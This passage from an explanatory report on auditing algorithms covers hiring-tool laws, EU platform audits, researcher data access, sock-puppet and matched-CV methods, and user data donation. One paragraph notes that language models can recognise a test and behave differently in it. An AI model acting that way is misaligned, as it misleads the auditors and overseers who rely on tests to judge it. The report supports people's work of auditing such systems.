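*Null Compliance* had described the department as unable to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, saying the law allowed the department to look for violations on its own initiative but that it rarely did. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which would take its checks beyond the published summaries. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

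The department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

A lawsuit may give access to more information than the city's Local Law 144 does, because US courts can order the parties to hand over documents and data, which an auditor under that law cannot do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker is suing the software vendor itself. He says that companies using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 positions. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, as Dunham reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

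### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors far stronger rights. Article 37 requires every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditors can demand relevant data, enter the company's premises and question its staff. They examine the whole range of the company's duties under the act, from content moderation to advertising. Because the company chooses and pays the auditors, these are second-party audits in this report's terms, but the act limits the auditors' dependence on the company, for example by banning fees that depend on the result.

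The act does not specify how much evidence is enough. A supplementary regulation requires only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leaves the rest to the auditor's judgement. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares four reports from the first wave of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024, and shows how differently auditors used that freedom. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok.

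| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks content | Auditors compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Auditors checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Auditors could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Auditors reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without a method or figures | Auditors accepted the age that users had stated | Auditors gave no opinion on protection of minors because of an open Commission case |
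| Allow no ad targeting by sensitive data, such as health | Auditors checked that advertisers had no such option | Auditors cited advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Auditors tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

None of the checks in the last row would catch an advertiser who used a combination of permitted interests to reach people with an illness. The auditors had the legal power to ask for more, but they followed an assurance standard derived from financial auditing, in which an auditor confirms that a control exists and works on the day of the check. A feed that keeps learning from its users may behave differently a month later, whereas a ledger probably won't.

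TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted that they lacked evidence, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones on evidence that was often no better. If that pattern holds, auditors have an incentive to disclose less about the limits of their audits. However, the comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

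Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned of something like this. They expected traditional auditing firms to standardise the work, and feared that more ambitious research methods would get lost among subcontracts and tight deadlines. *Beyond the Checkbox* proposes adding tests with simulated users. To check the rule on minors, an auditor would run fake accounts for 20 days, some posing as teenagers and others as young adults with the same interests, and count the personalised ads each group received. If the difference was not statistically significant, the auditor would take this as proof that the platform profiles minors, although a small test can miss a real difference.

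### Researchers' rights to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers whom the platform has not hired apply to a national regulator for specific non-public data. To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be safe, and agree to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must supply the data or propose another way to study the question. The detailed rules for these requests have applied since October 2025.

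The article also requires that the research help identify or explain systemic risks in the EU, or assess what platforms do about them. The act's broad list of such risks covers illegal content, fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health, among others. A study of whether a feed harms teenagers' health clearly fits, but a study of whether one version of the feed is more accurate than another would have to connect accuracy to a risk.

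A separate paragraph of Article 40 requires platforms to let eligible researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, collect data that anyone can already see, such as public posts and their like counts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for breaching this duty. X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, for instance by scraping, and its application process put needless obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

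The right to obtain data does not guarantee that the data are complete or accurate, and it does not extend beyond the EU. Terzis and colleagues note that the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 created no equivalent of the vetted researcher and only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on researchers' access to data and issue guidance.

### General-purpose and frontier AI models

The EU gave the Commission the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on their providers. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, test the model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the tests. If it finds a serious problem, it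 can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers allow deeper access to a system than any other law described here does, up to white-box access. But they belong to a regulator, and the AI Act has no counterpart to the DSA's vetted researchers. Academics who want to examine a model's internals need the Commission to appoint them or the company to agree.

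In the United States, the states have moved first. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to undergo an independent audit every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it alongside preparatory measures elsewhere:

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
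| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for the organisations that verify AI systems |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a legislative commission recommend how the state should license auditors |

The Illinois law also requires each developer to write and publish its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed that framework will learn little if the framework is weak. If California interprets the word "audit" broadly, some of the academics and journalists who have done much of the field's work would have to register before they could start.

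Even with good rules on access, auditors would still have to decide how to use it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

### Two agreements with pymetrics

The hiring company pymetrics has opened its systems to academics under two agreements, which led to very different findings. Its product has applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk tolerance, then recommends some applicants to the employer.

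Researchers at Northeastern University published an audit of it in 2021, under the contract whose payment and publication terms Bogen compared with HireVue's. They had access to source code, which few outside auditors get. The agreed scope was whether the company's software checked each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, as the company claimed. The software passed the audit, which examined whether the code applied the rule correctly, whether the models used demographic data directly, and whether staff could bypass the check.

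Critics objected that pymetrics had paid for an audit of its own claims and that the company's employees were co-authors of the published paper. They also thought the question too narrow, because an audit of the four-fifths check could not show whether the games predict job performance or whether employers should use them. The auditors defended the arrangement by saying that they had made its terms public and that companies need some incentive to open their code, which a practical and constructive audit gives them. That is a fair defence of the contract, but it does not answer the objection that the audit's question was too narrow.

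For a second study, published in 2026, pymetrics gave researchers records of more than four million applications submitted to 156 employers, under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence. The company's own earlier analysis had pooled all its applicants and found no disparity large enough to attract legal scrutiny. The researchers instead analyzed each of 1,746 positions separately, the normal approach under US hiring discrimination law. Lichtenberg reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) that about 11% of positions showed an adverse impact on Black applicants, and that those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black job seekers.

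Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. When the jobs are pooled, each group has 80 recommendations from 200 applications, so the impact ratio is 1.0. For finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

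The city's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to tell auditors to pool results in this way, so an audit could show no disparity even if the tool disadvantages Black applicants for finance jobs. But separate figures for each position rest on fewer applicants, so more of them will fall below 0.8 by chance. An auditor should report their uncertainty intervals and allow for the number of positions tested.

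With records from many employers, the researchers could also measure how often applicants were rejected everywhere they applied, which an audit of one employer could not show. Among people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if employers had decided independently. At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran its models on 1,000 applicants for every applicable position. None of the 1,000 was rejected for every position, but an applicant would need to apply to at least 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

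All of this depended on the company's goodwill. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they recommend a legal right of access like the one in the DSA.

### Audit-washing

A company can also use an audit to look accountable without changing anything. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, and applies the term to inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company is meeting laws or norms. In 2022, the US organisation Consumer Reports described how a company that pays for a voluntary audit can do this by choosing which products to submit and holding back failing ones, deciding how much the auditor sees, and misrepresenting the results in public.

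Even a harsh audit may achieve little. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and criticised its decision to keep up certain posts by President Trump. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and was not obliged to adopt any. The audit also had no predetermined standard and covered only the United States. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent, but sees a risk of audit-washing as long as such audits lack broader standards and a method that others could repeat and compare.

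A legally required audit can still give a misleading picture of a company's compliance. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated users' privacy to obtain outside assessments, which measure a company against goals it sets itself. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period the assessment covered.

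### Auditing without permission

An auditor with no statute or contract to rely on can still scrape public pages or open fake accounts, but most large platforms forbid both in their terms of service. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking those terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Sandvig and three other academics sued the government in 2016 because they wanted to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in another case in 2021.

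The companies can still sue on their own. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, partly for scraping posts to study hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish its critics, but by then the group had spent months defending itself. Scrapers also risk copyright claims, because they copy other people's work and may have to get around technical barriers to do it. Consumer Reports argued that the fear of such lawsuits significantly hinders good-faith research, whether or not a company would win.

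The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers from legal action if they meet certain conditions, such as protecting users' privacy. Legislators could write one into hacking, copyright and contract laws, as Consumer Reports recommends, or companies could add one to their own terms. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to add one for journalists and researchers, without success. In 2024 a group of AI researchers asked developers of language models for a similar promise, and also asked them not to suspend the accounts of people testing models in good faith. They wanted both because a company that agrees not to sue an auditor can still stop the audit by closing the auditor's account.

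## Testing from outside with controlled accounts and matched queries

An auditor with only a customer's access can run experiments on a system. If the system handles each input separately, as the CV-screening tool does, the auditor can run a matched-query test by sending inputs that differ in one attribute, such as a name, and comparing the outputs. If the system responds to a user's history, as a video feed does, the auditor needs sock-puppet accounts, which carry the legal risks described above.

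### Changing one attribute at a time

To test the CV tool, the auditor copies realistic CVs and changes only the name and anything that would contradict it, such as a pronoun. The auditor submits the copies in random order, so that an update to the tool during the test affects both groups alike. The auditor should also submit some CVs twice without changing them. If the tool gives identical copies different decisions 4% of the time, some of the disagreements between matched pairs are noise.

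A feed is harder to test because it depends on both who the user seems to be and what the user does. If an account with a woman's name follows fashion channels and an account with a man's name follows football channels, their feeds will differ, but the auditor can't tell whether the names or the channels caused the difference.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the effects of a user's personal details from those of their behaviour. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. For each post, the language model GPT-4o decided whether the account would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The model followed one of 14 written personas, each with an age, a gender, a home city and a set of political views. Each persona controlled 80 accounts,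 divided into four groups of 20. In one group, the details visible to X matched the persona. The other three groups each differed from it in one detail: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the IP address. The written persona was the same for all four groups, so their accounts followed the same rule of behaviour whatever details X could see.

The researchers define the effect they want to measure as

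Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, s₁ and s₀ are two values of a detail that X can see, such as an age of 55 or 25, and π is the rule of behaviour. Accounts with the same rule may still behave differently because of feedback, which Δ includes. If X shows the "older" account different posts, that account will like different posts, and those likes will change what X shows it next.

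Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average across all personas. Within single personas, about twice as many differences were statistically significant as chance would produce, and they went in both directions. Roughly half of those could therefore be false positives, and an auditor would need to repeat the test to find out which.

Accounts being compared should run at the same time, because what is popular changes within days. Morosini and colleagues also randomised when each session started. Each account also needs a clean history. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next.

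Identical control accounts show how much two feeds differ when the auditor varies nothing. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated several older audits and ran pairs of accounts with the same settings and behaviour. They measured similarity by dividing the number of hashtags two videos share by the total number of distinct hashtags across the two. The feeds of two identical accounts were about 10% similar, compared with 35% in one of the older audits. Among control accounts with the same setup, similarity ranged from 2% to 28%. An auditor who found a similarity of 5% between one account in Texas and one in New York could not attribute the difference to location, because identical accounts can differ as much.

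Auditors usually record a feed by scraping it. For each post on X, Morosini and colleagues saved the text, the author, the time, the numbers of likes and replies, the type of feed and what the account did. Saving the raw page as well is wise, because a script written for an old layout can miss items without warning. TikTok changed the structure of its pages several times while Mosnar and colleagues were collecting data. About a quarter of the items shown to their accounts were ads and a twentieth were livestreams, so the auditor also has to decide whether to count these.

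The auditor should make that decision, and choose the outcome, comparison and exclusions, before seeing any results, and preferably register these choices publicly. Mosnar and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. By the hashtag measure above, feeds from different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar to each other as feeds within the United States were. By their looser measure, which treats two videos as alike if they share any hashtag or part of one, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States. An auditor who picked the measure after seeing the results could report either a large effect of location or a modest one.

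The auditor also has to log the system's version, but platforms rarely publish one for a feed. The auditor can instead record the date, app version and device, and keep the control accounts running to detect sudden changes.

### How many accounts and queries

Suppose an auditor sends the CV tool one set of CVs with men's names and a separate set with women's names, and wants to be able to detect a pass rate of 50% for men against 45% for women. The usual settings are a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of CVs needed in each group is

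n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45, n is about 1,560. With 0.50 and 0.40 it is about 385, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the work.

Matched pairs need far fewer queries because the two CVs in a pair are equally good. Suppose the tool passes only the man's version in 7.5% of pairs and only the woman's in 2.5%. The gap is still five points, but the auditor needs only (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 306 pairs, or 612 submissions instead of 3,120.

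Audits that use sock-puppet accounts require more observations, because videos shown to the same account tend to resemble each other. If each account supplies m observations and the correlation between them is ρ, the auditor has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten observations per account and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, which raises the sample from 1,560 observations to about 4,370, or some 440 accounts per group. The table gives results for other numbers of observations.

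| Observations per account | Observations per group | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 4,370 | 440 |
| 50 | 16,900 | 340 |
| 200 | 63,700 | 320 |

Watching 200 videos per account instead of ten takes almost 15 times as many observations but reduces the number of accounts needed by only about 120. The auditor will need more than 310 accounts in each group, however long each account runs. Reporting only the total number of videos therefore makes an audit look more precise than it is.

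The same problem affects names. An auditor who puts one typically Black name and one typically white name on 10,000 CVs will learn a lot about those two names but little about others.

### Job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

By 2021, researchers had found that Facebook showed ads for jobs such as lumberjack to audiences skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser targeted a balanced audience. Facebook could have replied that its software was selecting for qualifications, which US law may allow. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed a test to rule out that explanation in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They ran pairs of ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform considered only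 qualifications, the two ads should have reached about the same proportion of women.

The researchers also paired ads for software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. They ran the two ads in each pair at the same time and to the same audience, so competition from other advertisers and the mix of people online affected both. Because LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, they built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with men from half of the counties and women from the other half, and inferred gender from the county. In some audiences they swapped the two halves.

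They repeated each pair with three audiences on each platform. All nine comparisons on Facebook showed a statistically significant difference by gender. For drivers and engineers, the difference ran in the same direction as the gender difference between the companies' existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and only barely. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the LinkedIn result is weak evidence of a gender difference.

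Nor do the LinkedIn results prove that its delivery was even. In one comparison, women accounted for 233 of the 474 views of the Domino's ad for which the researchers could infer gender (49.2%), and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54.5%). They tested such differences with

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the share of women in both groups together. Z comes to about 1.6 in size, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no skew or with a large one. A test of this size would usually detect a ten-point gap and often miss a five-point one. The researchers also could not infer gender for 31% to 44% of the views in the LinkedIn runs for which they give a breakdown. And the formula assumes independent views, which only the platform can verify, because only it knows who saw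 each ad.

In most of these tests, the researchers had asked the platform to find people likely to apply. Facebook might have blamed that instruction for the skew, so the researchers reran the ads with an instruction to reach as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed but stayed significant in at least two of three runs for each type of job. The advertiser's instruction may have increased the skew, but it was not the only cause. The experiments cost nearly $5,000 in total.

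Under its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta changed how it delivers housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used real ads to test the new system from outside. The system reduced disparities but raised the price of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement's metric would not have exposed this cost because it tracks how often people see an ad, not how many people see it.

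### Names on teaching applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the matched-CV method to language models. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and a recorded interview. As far as they knew, the district didn't use AI to assess applicants, so they built a simple screening tool. It gave a model the job requirements, the CV and the interview transcript, and asked for a summary and a hiring score from 1 to 5. The audit therefore tested how models might behave in a plausible use rather than a product on the market.

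They first compared the pass rates of the real applicants, much as New York City's hiring law requires. GPT-3.5 passed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. These differences were uncertain and could have come from the applicants' qualifications as easily as from the model.

To separate the two, the researchers made eight versions of every application, 6,408 in total, with one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, removed contradictory details such as a mention of a husband, and replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random from three similar Texas universities. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Without that check, an auditor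 who found no effect could not tell whether the model had inferred the applicant's race but not used it, or had not inferred it at all.

The eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. Because the eight versions of each application were not independent, the researchers grouped them by original application when calculating the uncertainty. The pattern persisted with GPT-3.5 when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance.

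Other studies from the same period found gaps in the opposite direction, so the result may depend on the job and the applicants. It is also weak evidence about current models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran a similar test on up to fourteen models, with 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for each model. With that many pairs, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.4 percentage points if a model gave the two applicants different answers in one pair out of ten.

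A name test measures only the effect of names and whatever else the auditor changes, however many pairs the auditor uses. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the groups' relative pass rates hardly changed. A simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. A tool that receives no names could pass a name test perfectly and still give people lower scores because of their dialect or the kind of jobs they have held.

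### Political videos on TikTok

The largest of these audits by effort studied TikTok before the 2024 US presidential election. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks, each on its own phone. They faked each phone's location so that it appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels that supported the Democrats, and three did the same with Republican channels. Three more accounts in Georgia skipped this stage. After a day's pause, each account watched ten recommended videos an hour for six days. The team then factory-reset the phones and started again.

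Three language models classified the videos by majority vote, using English transcripts, and student annotators checked 500 of the transcripts. Only 26% of the recommended videos had English transcripts. The researchers separately checked a sample of videos without transcripts and found a similar political mix.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. These figures seem to be percentage points, because attack videos alone differed by far more than a relative 7.5%. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time.

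Popularity is an unlikely but possible explanation for the skew towards Republican videos. The researchers simulated 48 feeds that chose videos by public measures such as likes, views and followers, and none produced a skew close to the one they had observed. TikTok also holds private data, such as how long people watch each video, but the researchers calculated that a hidden measure could explain the whole skew only if it favoured Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the most favourable public measures combined.

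The choice of training channels is a more serious weakness. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. The two sets of channels therefore differed in more than party, and TikTok may have treated people who watch politicians differently from people who watch independent creators.

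The researchers kept only 323 of their 567 runs. They had planned to exclude accounts that watched fewer than 500 videos, but lowered the limit to 150 when the accounts watched fewer than expected. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that they registered the plan before analysing the data, but only shortly before they finished collecting it. Changing a limit for a practical reason is legitimate, but an auditor who does so should report the results under both limits if enough data remain.

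### How these tests go wrong

Controlled accounts may not behave like real users. Those in the TikTok study watched each recommended video for up to ten seconds, regardless of topic. They were also new and registered with ages of 22 to 24, so the results may not apply to someone who has used the app for years. Letting a language model choose what to like makes an account's behavior more varied, but the model may act out a stereotype of a conservative or a progressive. Morosini and colleagues also instructed their model to do something active at least once every five posts. A flaw shared by both groups in a comparison is less likely to create a false difference between them, but the size of the effect may still be wrong for real users. Records from real users can help check this.

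Platforms also look for fake accounts. TikTok stepped up its detection after 11 November 2024, which ended the election study early. It banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their tests and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up testing there. If a platform bans more accounts from one group than from the other, the remaining accounts are no longer comparable, so the auditor should report losses for each group. Ordinary breakdowns cause losses too. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the election team's own description of its work, reports that the Texas phones went offline in late July and August, when nobody was available to fix them.

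A platform may also leave an account active but ignore some of what it does. Mosnar and colleagues used EU privacy law to request TikTok's records of their own accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. In a test of how likes affect the website's feed, TikTok may therefore not have registered most of the likes. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which compared the ads that TikTok showed to accounts aged 16–17 and 20–21, also used the desktop site. It signalled each account's interests by watching videos to the end, liking them and saving them. If the fault persisted, those likes may not have registered either.

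The steps that hide an account from the platform can deceive its users too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a study in which 102 fake accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users who did not know the accounts were fake. It recommends that researchers get ethics review for such work and tell the users afterwards. The accounts on X mostly avoided this problem because they never posted.

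Names can also mislead because they may signal class as well as race. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 names for each combination of race and gender, chosen because they strongly predicted both in voter records, but did not test what the names implied about class. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing Black and white names held by people with similar levels of education, and by reporting results for each name. If only three of the 20 names produce the gap in outcomes between groups, race alone probably does not explain it.

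Systems also change during and after a test. Earlier audits of TikTok found that following a creator affected the feed most. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work in early 2025, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The videos, the website and parts of the method had also changed, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to the algorithm. Running both groups at the same time prevents an update during the test from creating a false gap between them. The average will still mix two systems, so the auditor should also report the results from before and after the update separately.

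Language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. CVs copied from a famous experiment are an obvious clue, because the experiment may be in the model's training data. Auditors can make a test harder to spot by using real applications and new names, and by sending them through the product that employers use. They can also ask the model separately whether the material looks like a test, but a "no" is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the test.

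Training can distort the results even if the model does not recognise the test. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the hiring study, suggests that the disparities came from developers' efforts to correct bias after the main training. If so, a name test may measure that correction and reveal little about how the model treats a dialect or a gap in employment.

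### Known effects, unknown mechanisms

If the auditor avoids these problems, the test supports a narrow causal claim that changing this attribute, in these inputs, during this period, changed the output by this much. For the teaching applications, the changed names and pronouns caused the difference in scores. For the job ads, the delivery system caused the difference in audiences, because the targeting and timing were the same and the jobs needed similar skills. The TikTok study supports a looser claim that watching these Republican channels led to different recommendations from watching those Democratic ones. It does not show that party alone was responsible, or that TikTok meant to favour anyone.

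None of these tests shows how the system produced the effect, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names and found that Google's ads suggested an arrest record far more often for Black-sounding names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) gives two possible explanations, either of which would have produced the same ads. Google could have deliberately targeted those names, or the software could have learned the pattern from people's searches and clicks.

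Auditors can rule out some explanations with further experiments from outside, as the job-ad researchers did by changing the advertiser's instruction, but they cannot rule out others. Morosini and colleagues found more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts in X's recommended feed than in its chronological one. But the recommended feed also includes posts from people the user does not follow, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the wider range of posts. To separate them, an auditor would need the list of posts X considered for each account and the score it gave each one.

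## Collecting evidence from users

Tests with invented CVs and controlled accounts do not show how a system affects its real users. Those users see the system's output, and in the EU and the UK they have a legal right to copies of the data its provider holds about them. An auditor who persuades enough of them to help can study the system even if the provider refuses to cooperate. Users can donate an export of their data, install a browser extension that records their feeds, formally request their personal data, or answer a survey.

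### Donated data exports

Platforms let users download an archive of their own activity, in large part because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to it. The archive can include viewing and search histories, likes and private messages, from phones as well as computers. NORC, a US research organisation, used data donated by TikTok, Facebook and Instagram users to show that 10% of users saw about half of the gambling content. Sock-puppet accounts could not have shown how unevenly that content reaches real people.

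The auditor recruits users, often through a survey company, and asks them to request their archives. Participants then open their archives in a donation tool. Some tools, such as Port, run on the participant's own device and extract only the records the study needs. Participants look through these records, delete any they don't want to share, and send the rest. This makes consent more specific than a signature on a form, although few people can check thousands of entries.

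Most users asked to donate their data do not complete a donation. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (2024), Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate. About 80% were willing, but only a third of those succeeded. In *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, only 297 of 2,318 German users (12.8%) donated, although they were offered €5 for a first donation and €3 for each further one. Six months later, 202 of the 297 did not donate again. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that requesting longer periods of Facebook and Instagram data increased drop-out, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files.

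The donations that do arrive have gaps. In the German study, 40 of the 297 donors deleted something, usually comments, searches or the names of accounts, and often removed much of the data in that category. Instagram's archives covered only seven days of viewing, while TikTok's typically covered three months. Facebook changed the structure of its archive during the second round, and the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of donations as a result. Auditors can catch such changes early by downloading test archives throughout the fieldwork.

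Archives also contain messages and photographs from people who never agreed to take part. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* that researchers must still protect these people, even though participants have a right to their own archives. One tool, Dona, keeps only the times and lengths of messages, and the text never leaves the participant's browser. That is enough to study who writes the most in a conversation, but an auditor investigating harassment needs the text. The auditor can then remove names, restrict who may read the messages, and set a date for deleting them.

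### Browser extensions

A browser extension copies what a web page displays while the participant browses, so the auditor can see a feed in the order the user saw it. The participant agrees to the recording, installs the extension, browses as usual and removes it afterward. The recording also captures other people's posts, so the privacy problem remains.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used an extension to save the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two X feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. Because the extension captured both feeds for the same person, differences between users could not explain the results. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27% respectively. Only 599 of the study's 4,965 participants ran the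 extension at the end, although the researchers paid extra to those who did.

Desktop browser extensions miss what people do in phone apps. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited X users from two survey panels. On one, only 1,753 of the 4,293 people who began the screening task installed the extension, mainly because the others were using phones or unsupported browsers. The other panel could select desktop users in advance, and 1,036 of 1,333 installed it. The study still had no data from people who use X only on a phone. The researchers paid $20 to each person who finished, about $25,000 in total before the panels' fees.

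### Personal data requests and the audit of Uber

A formal request under Article 15 of the GDPR can obtain more data than a download button provides, because it covers the personal data in a company's internal systems, including profiles and scores. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such requests to audit Uber's pay and pricing in the UK, which kept this right after leaving the EU. Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare until early 2023, when it began to introduce dynamic pricing. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, and drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid.

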